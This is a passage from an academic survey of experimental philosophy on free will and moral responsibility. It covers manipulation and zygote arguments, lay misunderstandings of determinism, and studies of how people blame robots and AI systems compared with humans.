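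Andow and Cova reply that a compatibilist can consistently hold John responsible. They compare him with Mr Jones, a security guard who steals a car. Unknown to Mr Jones, neuroscientists have implanted a device that would have made him decide to steal it at midnight, but he decides on his own and the device plays no part. He could not have avoided stealing the car, yet most people hold him responsible because the theft came from his own decision. Many compatibilists agree, since they think responsibility requires an agent to be the source of the act but not to have had an alternative. In the story about the book, John killed his wife to marry his lover, so a reader may well think his motive produced the murder even though the book had made it inevitable.

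Andow and Cova report from two studies that judgments about fatalistic universes depended on whether participants thought the agent's mental states still played a part. This is what we would expect if people care about the source of an act, and it is evidence against the idea that they attribute free will indiscriminately. The dispute is hard to settle with the book story, however, because in that story John kills for a reason, yet his reasons make no difference to the outcome.

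### How many people understand determinism?

Samuel Murray (not the Dylan Murray who worked with Nahmias) and colleagues measured how common these mistakes are across seven descriptions of determinism from earlier experiments, including the supercomputer, Universes A and B, and the re-created universe. Their study was preregistered, meaning that they fixed its hypotheses and exclusion rules in advance. Each participant read one description and rated free will, responsibility, and two statements for each of three errors. The third error, intrusion, is reading indeterminism into a deterministic story. For each error, the table gives one of the two statements and the share of the 556 participants who on average agreed with the pair.

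| Error | Example | Made the error |
|---|---|---|
| Bypassing | It's not up to Jeremy whether or not to rob the bank | 69% |
| Fatalism | Jeremy will rob the bank no matter what | 82% |
| Intrusion | It was open for Jeremy to choose not to rob the bank when he decided to | 55% |

Nearly all participants made at least one error, and about a third made all three. Only 16 people made none. The researchers had already excluded the 43 people who failed a standard comprehension question, so questions of that kind did not reveal the problem.

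Among people who did not import indeterminism, those who made the bypassing error rated free will at 2.69 out of 7, compared with 4.16 for those who did not. People who did import indeterminism gave ratings of about 5.3 whether or not they made the bypassing error. Murray and colleagues conclude that we can learn little from such surveys about whether ordinary people are compatibilists or incompatibilists, because many answers on both sides rest on a misunderstanding.

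Some of these answers are less clearly errors than others. An incompatibilist would say that it really *isn't* up to Jeremy whether he robs the bank if determinism is true, so agreeing with that statement may be a philosophical position and not a mistake. Murray and colleagues answer that, in earlier work, agreement with it was closely associated with agreement that what Jeremy wants and believes "has no effect on what he does". But Björnsson's point was that people may read "no effect" as "no independent effect", so agreeing with that second statement may not be a mistake either. The fatalism statement can also be read charitably, since "no matter what" can mean "whatever anyone may hope or expect".

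The intrusion error is the hardest to explain away. One of its two statements is that there was at least a slight chance of Jeremy choosing otherwise even if everything beforehand, including the laws of nature, had been exactly the same, which contradicts determinism on any reading. People who make this error tend to give higher ratings of free will, so the best-established misunderstanding casts more doubt on the compatibilist answers than on the incompatibilist ones. The causal order is uncertain here too, since a reader who has decided that Jeremy acted freely may infer that he could have chosen otherwise.

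The study also weakens the contrast that started the debate. In the groups that read about Universes A and B, 51 per cent agreed that people in Universe A can be morally responsible, compared with 14 per cent in Nichols and Knobe's study. Only 60 per cent thought our universe was more like B. The new question left out the word "fully" and used a seven-point scale instead of yes or no, so this is not a strict test of the original result. It does suggest that the 14 per cent depended partly on the wording.

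### A mistake or a view of their own?

Murray and colleagues argue that if people who give these odd answers are not confused but simply have their own idea of determinism, that idea would be incoherent. Almost half of their participants combined intrusion with another error, which the researchers interpret as saying, for instance, both that Jeremy could have chosen otherwise and that he would have robbed the bank no matter what. If people do mean something else by determinism, their opinion about whether it rules out free will is not evidence about the determinism that philosophers argue over.

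This reply works less well against Rose and Nichols. They claim that people have a demanding idea of *decision*, not an unusual idea of determinism. Someone with that idea could understand determinism perfectly and still deny that anyone in Universe A decides anything. Knobe's experiments fit their claim, since his participants accepted that programs affect what computers do in a deterministic universe. Björnsson's results are better evidence against Rose and Nichols, because his participants' doubts about whether people decide at all did not account for their bypassing answers. Björnsson's own reading, that thoughts matter but add nothing of their own, fits the surveys on determinism best, although nobody has measured it directly.

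The intrusion error also affects how to interpret the high ratings Katie received when upbringing determined everyone's actions. The participants who read about her had passed a comprehension check, but in the study by Murray and colleagues, more than half of the participants who passed such a check still judged that the agent had a real chance of doing otherwise.

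## What if the agent was designed before birth?

In the experiments so far, the manipulated people already existed when the manipulation began. Even Dr. Z started with an infant from an orphanage. Readers can therefore imagine, as Sripada suspected, a deep self beneath the values the manipulator instilled. If the manipulator acted before the agent was born, there would be no earlier self to override. Alfred Mele built a manipulation argument around such a case in 2006.

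### Diana and Ernie

In Mele's story, a goddess called Diana wants a certain event to happen in thirty years' time. Her universe is deterministic, and from its laws and present state she works out that a particular zygote (an embryo at its earliest stage) will grow into a man, Ernie, who brings the event about. She assembles the zygote, atom by atom, in a woman called Mary. Thirty years later, Ernie is mentally healthy and has excellent self-control, and nobody has coerced him into any relevant attitude. He deliberates rationally, judges that a certain act is best and performs it, which brings about the event. Mele wrote the story so that Ernie meets a set of conditions that Mele had proposed as sufficient, on a compatibilist view, for acting freely.

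The zygote argument has three steps:

1. Ernie is neither free nor morally responsible for anything, because of how his zygote came about in a deterministic universe.
2. Where freedom and responsibility are concerned, the origin of Ernie's zygote does not differ significantly from that of a normal human zygote in a deterministic universe.
3. Determinism therefore rules out free action and moral responsibility.

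Step 2 is harder to resist than the corresponding claim about Plum, because Diana does nothing to Ernie during his life and an identical zygote formed by ordinary conception would grow into the same man. Compatibilists who want to reject the argument therefore have more reason to reject step 1. John Martin Fischer does so in *Zygote Argument Remixed*. He imagines an ordinary couple, John and Mary, who have equally specific intentions for the child they conceive, and he thinks these intentions are irrelevant to whether Ernie is responsible for what he does as an adult.

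Mickelson (2015), in *The Zygote Argument is invalid*, objects that steps 1 and 2 show at most that free action never occurs together with deterministic laws, not that the laws *prevent* it. The zygote argument thus has a transfer version and an explanatory version, as Pereboom's does. Both versions depend on the judgment that Ernie is not responsible.

### A prediction about good deeds

Cova wanted to know whether ordinary readers make that judgment and, if some do, why. He suspected that the deep self explanation applies here too, and that people see even an agent designed before birth as unable to act on his true values.

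Psychologists have found that people more easily believe that someone is good deep down than that someone is bad deep down. If readers excuse manipulated agents because their acts seem not to come from the deep self, they should find it easier to trace a good act to the deep self than a bad one. Manipulation should then reduce praise for a good act less than it reduces blame for a bad one, but nobody had tested this prediction.

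Cova first tested this in a pilot study using the version of Sripada's story of Bill and Dr. Z that has the extra paragraph about Bill's moral education. Half the readers learned that Bill killed Mrs. White and half that he saved her. Of 491 participants, 391 passed the comprehension and attention checks. They rated whether Bill was morally responsible, whether he deserved blame (or praise), and whether he deserved punishment (or reward), on a scale from −3 to 3 with 0 as neutral. Cova averaged the three answers into a responsibility score.

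With manipulation, the score fell from 2.61 to 1.29 for the killing and from 1.44 to 1.31 for the rescue. Cova predicted this pattern, but the small change for the rescue combines two opposite changes. Agreement that Bill was responsible for saving Mrs. White fell significantly, from 1.61 to 1.12, while agreement that he deserved a reward rose from 0.82 to 1.21, just short of statistical significance. Many participants had also taken the question about responsibility to ask whether Bill had a *duty* to save her, so Cova reworded it for his next study.

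### A murder foreseen

For Study 1, Cova described a world like ours, except that beings like the Greek and Roman gods secretly exist. The goddess Diane sees that if she creates a certain zygote and implants it in Mary's uterus, it is 100 per cent certain to become a man named Bill, who will kill his aunt on his thirtieth birthday to inherit early. She creates the zygote and never interferes again. Bill grows up as rational and self-controlled as other people. On his thirtieth birthday, after long deliberation, he kills his aunt on the basis of his deeply held values.

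In another version, Diane's forecast is imperfect. She estimates that the zygote has a 98 per cent chance of becoming Bill and that Bill has a 95 per cent chance of killing his aunt. In the control version, she foresees that a zygote she could create would probably become a bank robber called Ted, so she decides not to create it. Mary then conceives Bill in the ordinary way. Cova also wrote a version of each story in which Bill does a good deed, giving his inheritance to found a homeless shelter.

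He recruited 705 people and kept 532. When Diane had designed Bill and foreseen his act with certainty, 88 per cent of participants had a responsibility score above the midpoint (86 per cent in the murder case and 91 per cent in the shelter case). Most of them therefore did not accept step 1.

For the murder, the average score was 2.73 when Bill was conceived normally, 2.23 when Diane designed him with an imperfect forecast, and 1.90 when her forecast was certain. Both designed Bills scored reliably lower than the undesigned one, but their scores did not reliably differ from each other. Scores for the shelter hardly varied, from 1.66 to 1.87. Cova concludes that readers' judgments about these cases have nothing to do with determinism.

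His data do not support a conclusion that strong. The certain forecast lowered the score by 0.83 points and the imperfect one by 0.50, and on the question about blame alone, ratings of the two designed Bills differed reliably (1.74 with certainty and 2.28 without). A 95 per cent forecast is close to certain, so by Björnsson's reasoning about Dr. Z's near-certain success, readers with incompatibilist leanings might give these ratings.

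Cova's story also differs from Mele's, in which Diana builds Ernie because she wants the event to occur. Cova's Diane knows what Bill will do when she creates him, but readers don't learn whether she wants the aunt dead. The famine studies suggest that a third party's intention lowers blame, so readers might have blamed Bill a little less if Diane had planned the murder.

### A wallet with $500 in it

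Study 2 varies design and determinism separately. Diane now deduces the future from perfect knowledge of the present and the laws of nature, which makes the determinism more explicit. In half the stories she creates the zygote, and in the other half she only notices that Mary is pregnant and does not interfere. She predicts Bill's act either with certainty or with 67 per cent probability. Cova also replaced the murder, in case readers' wish to blame Bill had led them to ignore the rest of the story. Bill now finds a wallet containing $500 and either keeps it or returns it to its owner.

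Cova kept 1,111 of 1,350 participants. The table gives their average responsibility scores, with those of a later group in the last row.

| How Bill came to exist | Keeps the wallet | Returns it |
|---|---|---|
| Designed, act certain | 0.85 | 1.82 |
| Designed, act 67% likely | 0.99 | 1.80 |
| Not designed, act certain | 0.92 | 2.09 |
| Not designed, act 67% likely | 1.11 | 1.99 |
| No goddess in the story | 1.25 | 1.87 |

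Among the four versions with a goddess, neither design nor certainty had a reliable effect on the score. Of those who read that Bill was designed and that his act was certain, 78 per cent still scored above the midpoint. But readers were neutral on average about whether Bill deserved punishment for keeping the wallet, even when nobody had designed him, so manipulation could hardly lower that rating much.

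Cova also suspected that his control story was not neutral, because readers might partly blame a goddess who foresaw that Bill would keep the wallet and could have prevented it. He therefore gave a story without gods to another 300 people, of whom he kept 255. Readers of the story in which Bill was designed held him slightly but reliably less responsible for keeping the wallet than this group did (0.85 against 1.25), and about equally responsible for returning it.

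That difference of 0.40 is the only reliable effect on the overall score in Study 2, but it cannot be attributed to design because the two stories differ in whether there is a goddess, whether she makes Bill and whether his act is certain. Cova also collected the new answers separately, though from the same platform and at the same time of day, so readers were not randomly assigned to the two groups.

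### Why are good acts different?

In the pilot and in Study 1, manipulation lowered responsibility for bad acts and left it almost unchanged for good ones. Mele had expected something similar among philosophers undecided about compatibilism. He thought some of them would be inclined to excuse Ernie for poisoning his aunt but might feel differently if Ernie had donated $200 to a homeless shelter. Cova says the deep self explanation is the only one available for this asymmetry, since it predicted the asymmetry in advance.

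If the explanation is right, ratings of the deep self should show the asymmetry too. Cova asked participants to rate statements such as "It's what Bill really wanted deep down that caused him" to act. The table, calculated from Cova's published averages, shows how far each average rating fell when Bill was manipulated or designed. For Studies 1 and 2, it uses the cases with the certain forecast.

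| Comparison | Responsibility, bad / good act | Deep self, bad / good act | Free will, bad / good act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 1.32 / 0.13 | 0.73 / 0.48 | 1.87 / 1.50 |
| Study 1 | 0.83 / 0.16 | 0.65 / 0.45 | 1.12 / 0.93 |
| Study 2, control with goddess | 0.26 / 0.17 | 0.13 / 0.36 | 0.26 / 0.67 |
| Study 2, no goddess | 0.40 / 0.05 | 0.29 / 0.07 | 0.53 / 0.68 |

Only the last row fits the prediction well. In the pilot, the deep self rating fell about two thirds as much for the rescue as for the killing, but responsibility fell only a tenth as much. Cova acknowledges the same problem in Study 1, where the deep self rating for the shelter fell reliably but responsibility did not. The difference between good and bad acts in the deep self ratings was not reliable in either study.

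In Study 2, the effect of design on deep self ratings depends on the control. Compared with the story in which Diane watches an undesigned Bill, design reliably lowered the ratings when Bill returned the wallet but not when he kept it, the reverse of the prediction. Compared with the story without a goddess, design reliably lowered them when he kept the wallet but not when he returned it. The mediation analysis in which the deep self accounted for the whole effect of manipulation used the story without a goddess as its control.

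Ratings of the deep self fell in some of these stories, even though Bill has no earlier self and readers learned that he acted on his deeply held values. Sripada's idea that the manipulator's values cover the person's own is hard to apply here. Björnsson's proposal that such ratings partly describe where a person's motives came from fits more easily, since Diane's involvement would count even if she replaced nothing in Bill.

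Another possible explanation of the asymmetry is that readers blame a maker more readily than they credit one. *The Moral Standing of Created Agents* (2026) provides some support for this from seven preregistered experiments with 2,499 participants. In one, an inventor called Eliza assembles a creature from human body parts. It looks like a man, has average human mental abilities, and either drowns a dog or saves one from drowning. Across the experiments that measured these judgments, participants blamed Eliza more for harm than they praised her for good, and they usually agreed more strongly that she owned the creature if it had done harm.

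If readers reacted to Diane in the same way, they would also blame her for the murder but give her little credit when Bill founds a shelter. This is a conjecture, because Cova did not ask about Diane's responsibility and the experiments on Eliza did not measure her creature's. Phillips and Shaw also found little evidence in their stories that blaming a third party more reduces blame for the agent.

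The free will ratings suggest another possibility. They fell for good acts as well as bad ones, as one would expect if readers thought that Diane's design limited Bill's options whatever he did. In *Manipulation Arguments and the Freedom to do Otherwise*, Todd asks why Diana isn't worried that Ernie will use his free will in a way she doesn't want. He takes her calm as a sign that Ernie is not free to do otherwise, and suggests that this intuition is stronger than the intuition that Ernie is not responsible. The philosopher Susan Wolf has argued that blame requires the ability to do otherwise but praise for a good act does not. Readers who agreed with her would lower their free will ratings for both kinds of act but their responsibility ratings only for bad acts, much as in the pilot and Study 1. Cova left the free will ratings out of his analysis because he doubts that the ordinary notion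 of free will matches the philosophers' one. He didn't ask whether Bill could have done otherwise, and the average free will rating was still on the "agree" side even for the designed Bill.

### The two versions of the argument

Step 1 of the transfer version is doubtful, at least if it depends on what most people think, because large majorities in both studies held the designed Bill responsible. Fischer's *Initial Design, Manipulation, and Moral Responsibility* (2021) offers an error theory of the zygote argument's appeal, but most of Cova's participants did not find the argument's starting point appealing.

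The defender's best answer is to adopt the weaker premise that manipulation merely reduces responsibility, which Todd defends in *A new approach to manipulation arguments*. The murder story in Study 1 supports this premise, since design lowered the responsibility score from 2.73 to 1.90. But step 2 then implies that determinism alone reduces responsibility by as much. Cova tested this with the Bill who was not designed but whose act Diane foresees with certainty. Readers held him about as responsible as the Bill whose act was only 67 per cent likely.

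A defender can reply that step 2 is about how the two men actually compare, whatever readers notice. If Bill is the same whoever made the zygote, people who blame one Bill less than the other should justify the difference. That is reasonable, but a compatibilist can respond by blaming the designed Bill just as much, as Fischer would. *Manipulation and mitigation* describes a different reply to Todd, from Hannah Tierney, in which the compatibilist admits that manipulation mitigates responsibility. If responsibility comes in degrees, the argument may show only that determined people are somewhat less responsible than we thought, which falls short of incompatibilism.

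The explanatory version works only if determinism is what excuses Ernie. Study 1 is evidence against this only to the extent that a 95 per cent forecast is a fair test of indeterminism. The 67 per cent forecast in Study 2 is a better test, but the acts were milder and there was almost no excusing to explain. Mickelson's rival explanation, luck in one's make-up, fits the imperfect forecasts better, because Bill still owes his make-up to Diane when his act is only probable. But a normally conceived Bill doesn't choose his make-up either, and readers gave him nearly the highest possible score for the murder.

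## Do people blame robots and AI systems as they blame humans?

Most of Cova's participants blamed Bill for murdering his aunt, although a goddess had designed him and knew what he would do. Engineers design robots too, but a robot isn't a person, and many philosophers think it makes no sense to blame one. Robert Sparrow, who has written about autonomous weapons, says we "typically baulk" at the idea. On this view, a robot can be to blame only in the sense that traffic can be to blame for a delay, meaning that it caused it. To find out whether ordinary people agree, researchers usually give some participants a story about a human and others the same story with a machine in the human's place.

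### A robot at the railway switch

Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015) reported the first comparison of this kind in *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?*, using two online experiments with 316 people in total. In their version of the trolley problem, a repairman or "an advanced state-of-the-art repair robot" is inspecting the switches in a coal mine and notices four miners in a train without brakes. The four will die unless the repairman or robot diverts the train onto a side track, where it will kill one other miner. Participants blamed the robot more than the repairman for leaving the train on its course.

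The same research group has repeated the experiment several times. Malle and Scheutz (2016), in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, added drawings of the agent, who was a man, a humanoid robot, a mechanical-looking robot or a stationary AI system with surveillance cameras. Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021), in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, ran the story in Japan, then a variant in Japan and the United States in which the agent stops the train by opening a chute, which also kills a miner. Participants rated how much blame the agent deserved on a slider that started at zero, for no blame at all. The table gives the average ratings and, for the 2016 experiments, includes only the mechanical-looking robot among the artificial agents.

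| Experiment | Human kills one | Robot kills one | Human lets four die | Robot lets four die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malle and Scheutz, Experiment 1 | 47.9 | 24.0 | 27.8 | 31.4 |
| Malle and Scheutz, Experiment 3 | 49.9 | 33.6 | 32.2 | 38.7 |
| Komatsu and colleagues, Experiment 1 | 38.3 | 36.3 | 22.0 | 30.4 |
| Komatsu and colleagues, Experiment 2 | 41.2 | 42.4 | 14.3 | 23.7 |

In all four experiments, participants blamed the robot more than the human for letting four miners die. They blamed it much less than the human for killing one miner in the first two experiments, and about as much in the last two.

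Much of that discrepancy probably comes from which participants the researchers counted. Some people refuse to blame a machine at all, explaining that a robot has no moral compass or conscious thought, or that it only follows programs and the programmers are to blame. In the three 2016 experiments, 35.5, 32.5 and 23 per cent of participants answered this way, which roughly fits the usual summary that 60 to 70 per cent of people are willing to blame a robot. Those who refused often set the slider to zero. The 2016 averages include them, but Komatsu and colleagues removed them before comparing blame.

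The analysis of the last experiment left out 151 of the 703 people who had read about a robot. If all 151 had given a blame rating of zero and were spread evenly over the two versions, the average for the robot that kills one miner would be about 33 instead of 42.4, clearly below the human's 41.2. The average for the robot that lets four die would be about 19, still above the human's 14.3. So the finding that people blame a robot as much as a human for killing the one miner holds only for people who are willing to blame a robot.

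The extra blame for inaction is more stable, but it is small. Across a series of studies with more than 3,000 Americans, people's responses to humans and robots differed by an average of a quarter of a standard deviation, and some experiments do not detect an effect of that size. Malle and Scheutz did not find it in their second experiment, which had 941 participants, and it disappeared in their first when the story described directing the train "toward the single miner". In the 2021 study, the American participants alone did not reliably show it.

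Komatsu and colleagues suggest that people can easily imagine being the repairman and understand why he hesitates to kill, but find this harder with a robot. If they are right, the difference in blame comes more from leniency toward the man than from harshness toward the robot. The difference was largest, at almost 17 points, among participants who thought sacrificing the one miner was permissible and then read that the agent had not done so.

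*Innocence over utilitarianism* provides evidence against another possibility, that people simply want robots to save as many lives as they can. In its eight experiments, with 3,752 participants in total, people approved more of a robot that rescued one innocent accident victim than of a robot that rescued the two people who had caused the accident.

A robot's appearance also seems to matter, though it is not clear how. In 2016, only the mechanical-looking robot produced the unusual pattern. Participants judged the humanoid robot and the stationary AI much as they judged the man, blaming them more for acting than for doing nothing. But Neuroscience News' *The Appearance of Robots Affects Our Perception* describes a University of Helsinki project in which people considered a humanoid robot's decisions less ethically sound than the same decisions by a human or a traditional-looking robot. Judgments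 of how ethical a decision is may differ from judgments of how much blame it deserves. Participants in the third 2016 experiment were also more reluctant to blame the stationary AI than either robot. Of those who saw its picture, 45 per cent refused to blame it, compared with 26 per cent for the robots.

### An employee, a company and a robot

In a trolley dilemma, a reasonable person could defend either choice. Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, instead used a clearer case of wrongdoing, in which an agent risks other people's health. They suspected that people blame robots because they attribute mens rea to them, the guilty states of mind, such as intention, knowledge or recklessness, that make an act culpable.

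The analysis covers 513 participants, who each read one of twelve versions of a story about Jarvis, who manages the potato fields of a farming company called Shill & Co. Jarvis is an employee, a subcontracting firm, or "a robot equipped with artificial intelligence, which can make its own decisions". This year Jarvis uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater, and knows about this side effect in only half the versions. Then either a dry season leaves the water badly polluted and many people fall seriously ill, or heavy rain dilutes the fertiliser and nobody suffers.

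Participants cared most about whether Jarvis knew. Knowledge substantially raised ratings of wrongness and blame for all three kinds of agent, and when Jarvis knew, average blame was above the midpoint of the scale even for the robot. Ratings of wrongness did not differ reliably between the three agents, and the firm received about as much blame as the employee. Stuart and Kneer describe blame as relatively similar across the three agents, which is fair as a broad summary, but participants blamed the robot somewhat less than the other two in every version except the one where Jarvis did not know and nobody fell ill.

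Participants also attributed about as much knowledge to the robot as to the employee and the firm, and on average they denied that any of the three wanted to pollute the water. Stuart and Kneer think this explains why the moral judgments were so alike. However, half the participants had just read "Jarvis knows this", so agreeing that Jarvis knew may show little more than that they had read the story carefully. The experiment shows that people accept a story in which a robot knows something, and that they blame the robot more when it does, but not whether they would attribute knowledge to a robot if the story described only its behaviour.

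### Does the robot really know?

People say that a phone "thinks" it is in another city without believing that the phone has thoughts. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the intentional stance, in which we treat something as if it had beliefs and desires because that is the easiest way to predict what it will do. Stuart and Kneer considered an error theory based on this habit, according to which people see a robot pursuing a goal, speak of it as if it had beliefs, and then blame it as they would blame anyone with those beliefs. If the beliefs were only a manner of speaking, people should use more cautious language when they get the chance.

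To test this, Stuart and Kneer showed participants the story again with four statements on one screen. The statements were that Jarvis knew the water would be polluted, "knew" it (in quotation marks), had information that it would be, or was aware that it would be. Participants did not favour the cautious wordings for the robot any more than for the human or the firm. Stuart and Kneer conclude that people mean it literally when they say a robot knows something.

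The test was too easy to pass because participants rated each statement separately and could agree with all four. Someone who thinks that a robot merely stores information could agree that it "had information" and also, speaking loosely, that it knew. Among participants who read about the robot, ratings of the statements with and without quotation marks correlated at 0.97, so they may hardly have noticed the marks. Asking them to choose the most accurate statement would have been more informative. In a study by Jaime Banks, which Stuart and Kneer cite, about 60 per cent of participants said no when she asked them directly whether a particular robot had a mind.

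People do distinguish between machines, however. Kneer and Stuart (2021), in *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, gave 347 people the fertiliser story with one of three robots. All three robots are aware of a 20 per cent probability that the fertiliser will pollute the groundwater, and use it anyway. The simplest has concepts such as potato, dollar and yield, but not pollution or human health. The second has all these concepts and a "theory of mind", the ability to form and test hypotheses about what people think and feel. The third also has something like emotions. For example, it associates distress with a low battery.

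Participants were much less inclined to say that the simplest robot knew it was putting people's health at risk, and they blamed it much less than the other two. The second and third robots did not differ reliably on either question. Kneer and Stuart think people begin to see a machine as blameworthy once it has theory of mind. But the second robot has both theory of mind and the concepts of pollution and health, while the simplest has neither, so the experiment can't show which of them made the difference. The concepts might be enough, because a robot without the concept of human health can hardly know that it is endangering anyone's health.

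Apparent emotion may still affect what people think a robot understands. In *Perceived Morality of Robot and Human*, Georgiou, Flanagan and colleagues (2025) told participants about the capabilities of a robot or a human who had done something wrong. Participants attributed more desire and moral knowledge to robots with emotional backstories than to other robots. Attributing these mental states to a robot need not lead people to blame it more.

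### Less blame when people fall ill

People usually blame a human more when a risky act turns out badly, even if luck alone made the difference. Stuart and Kneer found the reverse for the robot, which participants blamed less when the water made people ill than when the rain prevented any harm. The difference was barely statistically significant when the robot knew about the pollution, and fell just short of significance when it did not.

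They suggest that people who read about real victims want someone who can answer for the harm. Blaming the robot would let the responsible humans off, so people play down the robot's guilt and keep looking for those humans. When nobody has suffered, people have less reason to look for anyone else, so they blame the robot freely. But the participants rated only Jarvis, so the experiment doesn't show whether they shifted the blame to a human.

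Kneer and Stuart's experiment with the three robots allows a partial test, because it used nearly the same story and also asked about Shill & Co. Participants blamed the robot about equally whether or not anyone fell ill. All 347 of them read about a robot, compared with 181 in the first experiment, so the second had a better chance of detecting the drop. The outcome also did not reliably change how much participants blamed the company, although it came close. Being able to blame the company separately might have removed the need to spare the robot, but only if participants expected the questions about the company, since those about the robot came first.

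Research on self-driving cars also counts against the explanation. According to Stuart and Kneer, a study by Joo-Wha Hong found that people blame AI drivers more than human drivers for the same accidents, and that the gap widens as the harm increases. If people shielded machines from blame in order to find a human culprit, the gap should narrow with greater harm. Crashes differ from polluted water, so this doesn't refute the fertiliser result. But the drop was marginal, one attempt to repeat it failed, and Hong found the opposite, so it may well have been a chance result.

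### Less blame for some machines, more for others

Other comparisons have found larger differences between humans and machines. Shank and DeSanti used seven real-life scenarios in which software did something that would be a moral violation if a human had done it. In one, an AI judging a beauty contest chose almost only lighter-skinned women as winners. Stuart and Kneer report that participants were comfortable calling the AI's action wrong, but fewer than half would call it a moral violation. According to *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, participants judged the AI significantly less harshly than others judged humans in the control conditions. In a follow-up by Shank, DeSanti and Maninger, which included a bot that posted hate speech on Twitter, participants again tended to find the AI less at fault than the human.

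Like Hong, Liu and Du found the opposite with self-driving cars. Their participants blamed an AI driver more than a human one and found its actions less acceptable. But Kneer and Stuart mention another study in which people blamed an AI-driven car that struck a pedestrian less than they blamed a human driver. PsyPost's *New scientific findings highlight the complexity of moral judgments of AI agents* describes a trolley experiment in which participants blamed an AI more than a human whichever choice it made. Other studies found no difference. Hong and Williams told participants that either an official or an AI had used racist assumptions to decide on a prisoner's parole, and participants blamed the two equally.

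The beauty contest and the parole decision both involve racial bias, so the subject of the story doesn't explain why the results differ. People may blame humans and machines similarly when a story gives both the same reasons, and differently when readers have to imagine the reasons. The parole story gives the official and the AI the same racist assumptions, and the fertiliser story states what each Jarvis knows. If the contest story gives no reason for the choices, readers may readily suspect a human judge of prejudice but assume that the AI was only applying a bad formula. With a car crash or a runaway train, they may imagine a frightened person doing his best, and be less forgiving of the machine.

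This is a conjecture based on comparing different experiments, but some other findings support it. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) reports more than 80 randomised experiments and concludes that people judge machines mainly by outcomes and humans more by intentions. We would expect this if readers look for the reasons behind a human's act but often don't look for those behind a machine's. And when Shank and DeSanti gave readers information about an AI system's algorithm, readers attributed more mental states to the system and blamed it more.

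The most recent comparison, *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham 2025), reports three studies of interactions between humans and autonomous machines. Participants blamed agents who violated a norm more than agents who conformed to it, and this did not depend on whether the agent was a human or a machine. Meier and colleagues conclude that people hold machines to human standards when they perceive them as autonomous actors. This agrees with the results of the fertiliser story, in which the robot "can make its own decisions". The finding is weaker evidence about software that readers regard as somebody's tool.

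### What do people mean when they blame a machine?

A participant who gives a robot 40 points of blame might mean that it did wrong and deserves reproach. She might also mean only that it malfunctioned, or that it caused the harm, the way people blame traffic for a delay.

In the fertiliser story, the simplest of the three robots received much less blame than the others, although each did the same thing with the same effect, so participants were not judging causation alone. They rated the use of the fertiliser as equally wrong whichever robot was responsible, which suggests that they may have used "wrong" to judge the act and "blame" to judge the agent. Malle and Scheutz's first experiment also supports this distinction, since 35.5 per cent of participants refused to blame machines, but only 16.9 per cent refused to say whether what a machine did was morally wrong.

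The idea that people who blame a robot are only reporting a malfunction is harder to rule out. A robot that ignores a danger it was told about seems more defective than one that could never have understood the danger, so participants who were thinking about defects could also give the simplest robot the lowest rating. But van der Woerdt and Haselager found that people blame a robot more when it seems to fail through lack of effort than through lack of ability. A robot that lacks an ability is more obviously faulty, so people who were only reporting faults should have blamed it at least as much.

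The explanations people give for blaming robots also sound moral. When Voiklis and colleagues asked participants to justify high ratings of blame, the participants referred to the agent's thoughts, intentions and capacity to choose, whether the agent was a robot or a human. This evidence is not conclusive, because participants who have just read that a robot "decides" something will naturally use the same vocabulary.

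The wording of the story and the question can change the results considerably. *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots* reports seven experiments comparing the good and bad consequences of a robot's or a human's actions. When the stories used mental vocabulary, participants held the robot more responsible for bad consequences than for good ones. The pattern reversed after the researchers removed that vocabulary and clarified the question about moral responsibility.

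Participants who morally blame a robot may not think that it deserves to suffer for what it did. They use sliders and scales to rate how much blame the robot "deserves", a word that suggests Pereboom's basic desert. But they may mean blame in the forward-looking sense, which is easier to apply to a machine. Stuart and Kneer point out that some AI systems will receive feedback in ordinary language, including blame, and adjust their behaviour to it. A participant who thinks of blame as this kind of correction could give a robot a high rating without believing that it deserves anything. Her rating would then have no bearing on whether a manipulated agent lacks the responsibility that Pereboom's argument is about.

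## When do people think a machine has free will?

A participant who blames a robot only to correct it need not think that it acts freely. When experimenters ask about free will directly, the answers depend largely on whether participants think the robot is conscious. "Conscious" has two meanings here. A being is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be that being, as there is something it is like to be in pain or to see red. Access consciousness requires only that information is available for reasoning, speech and the control of action, whether or not the system feels anything.

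### Sal and the wallet

Shepherd (2014), in *Consciousness, free will, and moral responsibility*, asked 179 people to imagine a future in which engineers build humanoid machines with computers instead of brains. These machines look, talk and act just like humans, and people can tell them apart only with something like an X-ray. Some participants read that the machines feel pain, experience emotions, see colours and consciously deliberate about what to do. Others read that the machines do none of these things, even when they say "Ouch!". One machine, Sal, then notices that a man has left his wallet on a café table, and either steals it or returns it.

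Participants rated on a scale from 1 to 6 whether Sal acted of his own free will. The average was 4.98 for the conscious Sal and 2.97 for the unconscious one, and it made no difference whether he stole the wallet or returned it. (The published scale labels are reversed, but Shepherd's discussion makes clear that higher numbers mean more agreement.) Shepherd reports that ratings of moral responsibility, blame or praise, control and whether Sal decided closely followed the ratings of free will, but gives no averages for them. Answers about the unconscious Sal varied widely, so some participants must have thought that he acted freely.

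The two Sals behave identically, so the result is awkward for theories that tie responsibility to what an agent can do. Reasons-responsive theories, for example, hold agents responsible if the process behind their acts recognises reasons and reacts to them flexibly, and the unconscious Sal seems to do this as well as anybody. But the story takes away his conscious deliberation along with his feelings, so readers may have denied him free will because they thought he never really considers what to do.

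Shepherd also tested whether consciousness matters only as a sign of an agent's deep self. In one experiment, 144 people read about Jim, who punches Larry in a bar. Jim is either a brawler who is proud of his fights or a pacifist who teaches conflict resolution. He punches Larry with either his right hand or his left, which he can't consciously control because of a neurological defect. Ratings of Jim's free will depended far more on which hand he used than on whether the punch was in character. With the right hand, they averaged 5.80 for the brawler and 5.37 for the pacifist. With the left, they averaged 2.91 and 2.14.

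When Jim's hand acts on its own, however, he lacks more than awareness. In another experiment, Jim has a blind side, where he processes what he sees without being conscious of it, and he punches Larry there. Free will ratings fell much less than in the hand case, from 5.64 to 4.17 for the brawler and from 5.06 to 4.21 for the pacifist, and most readers still thought that Jim acted freely. People may therefore care less about whether an agent is conscious of a particular act than about whether the agent is conscious at all.

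### Which part of consciousness counts?

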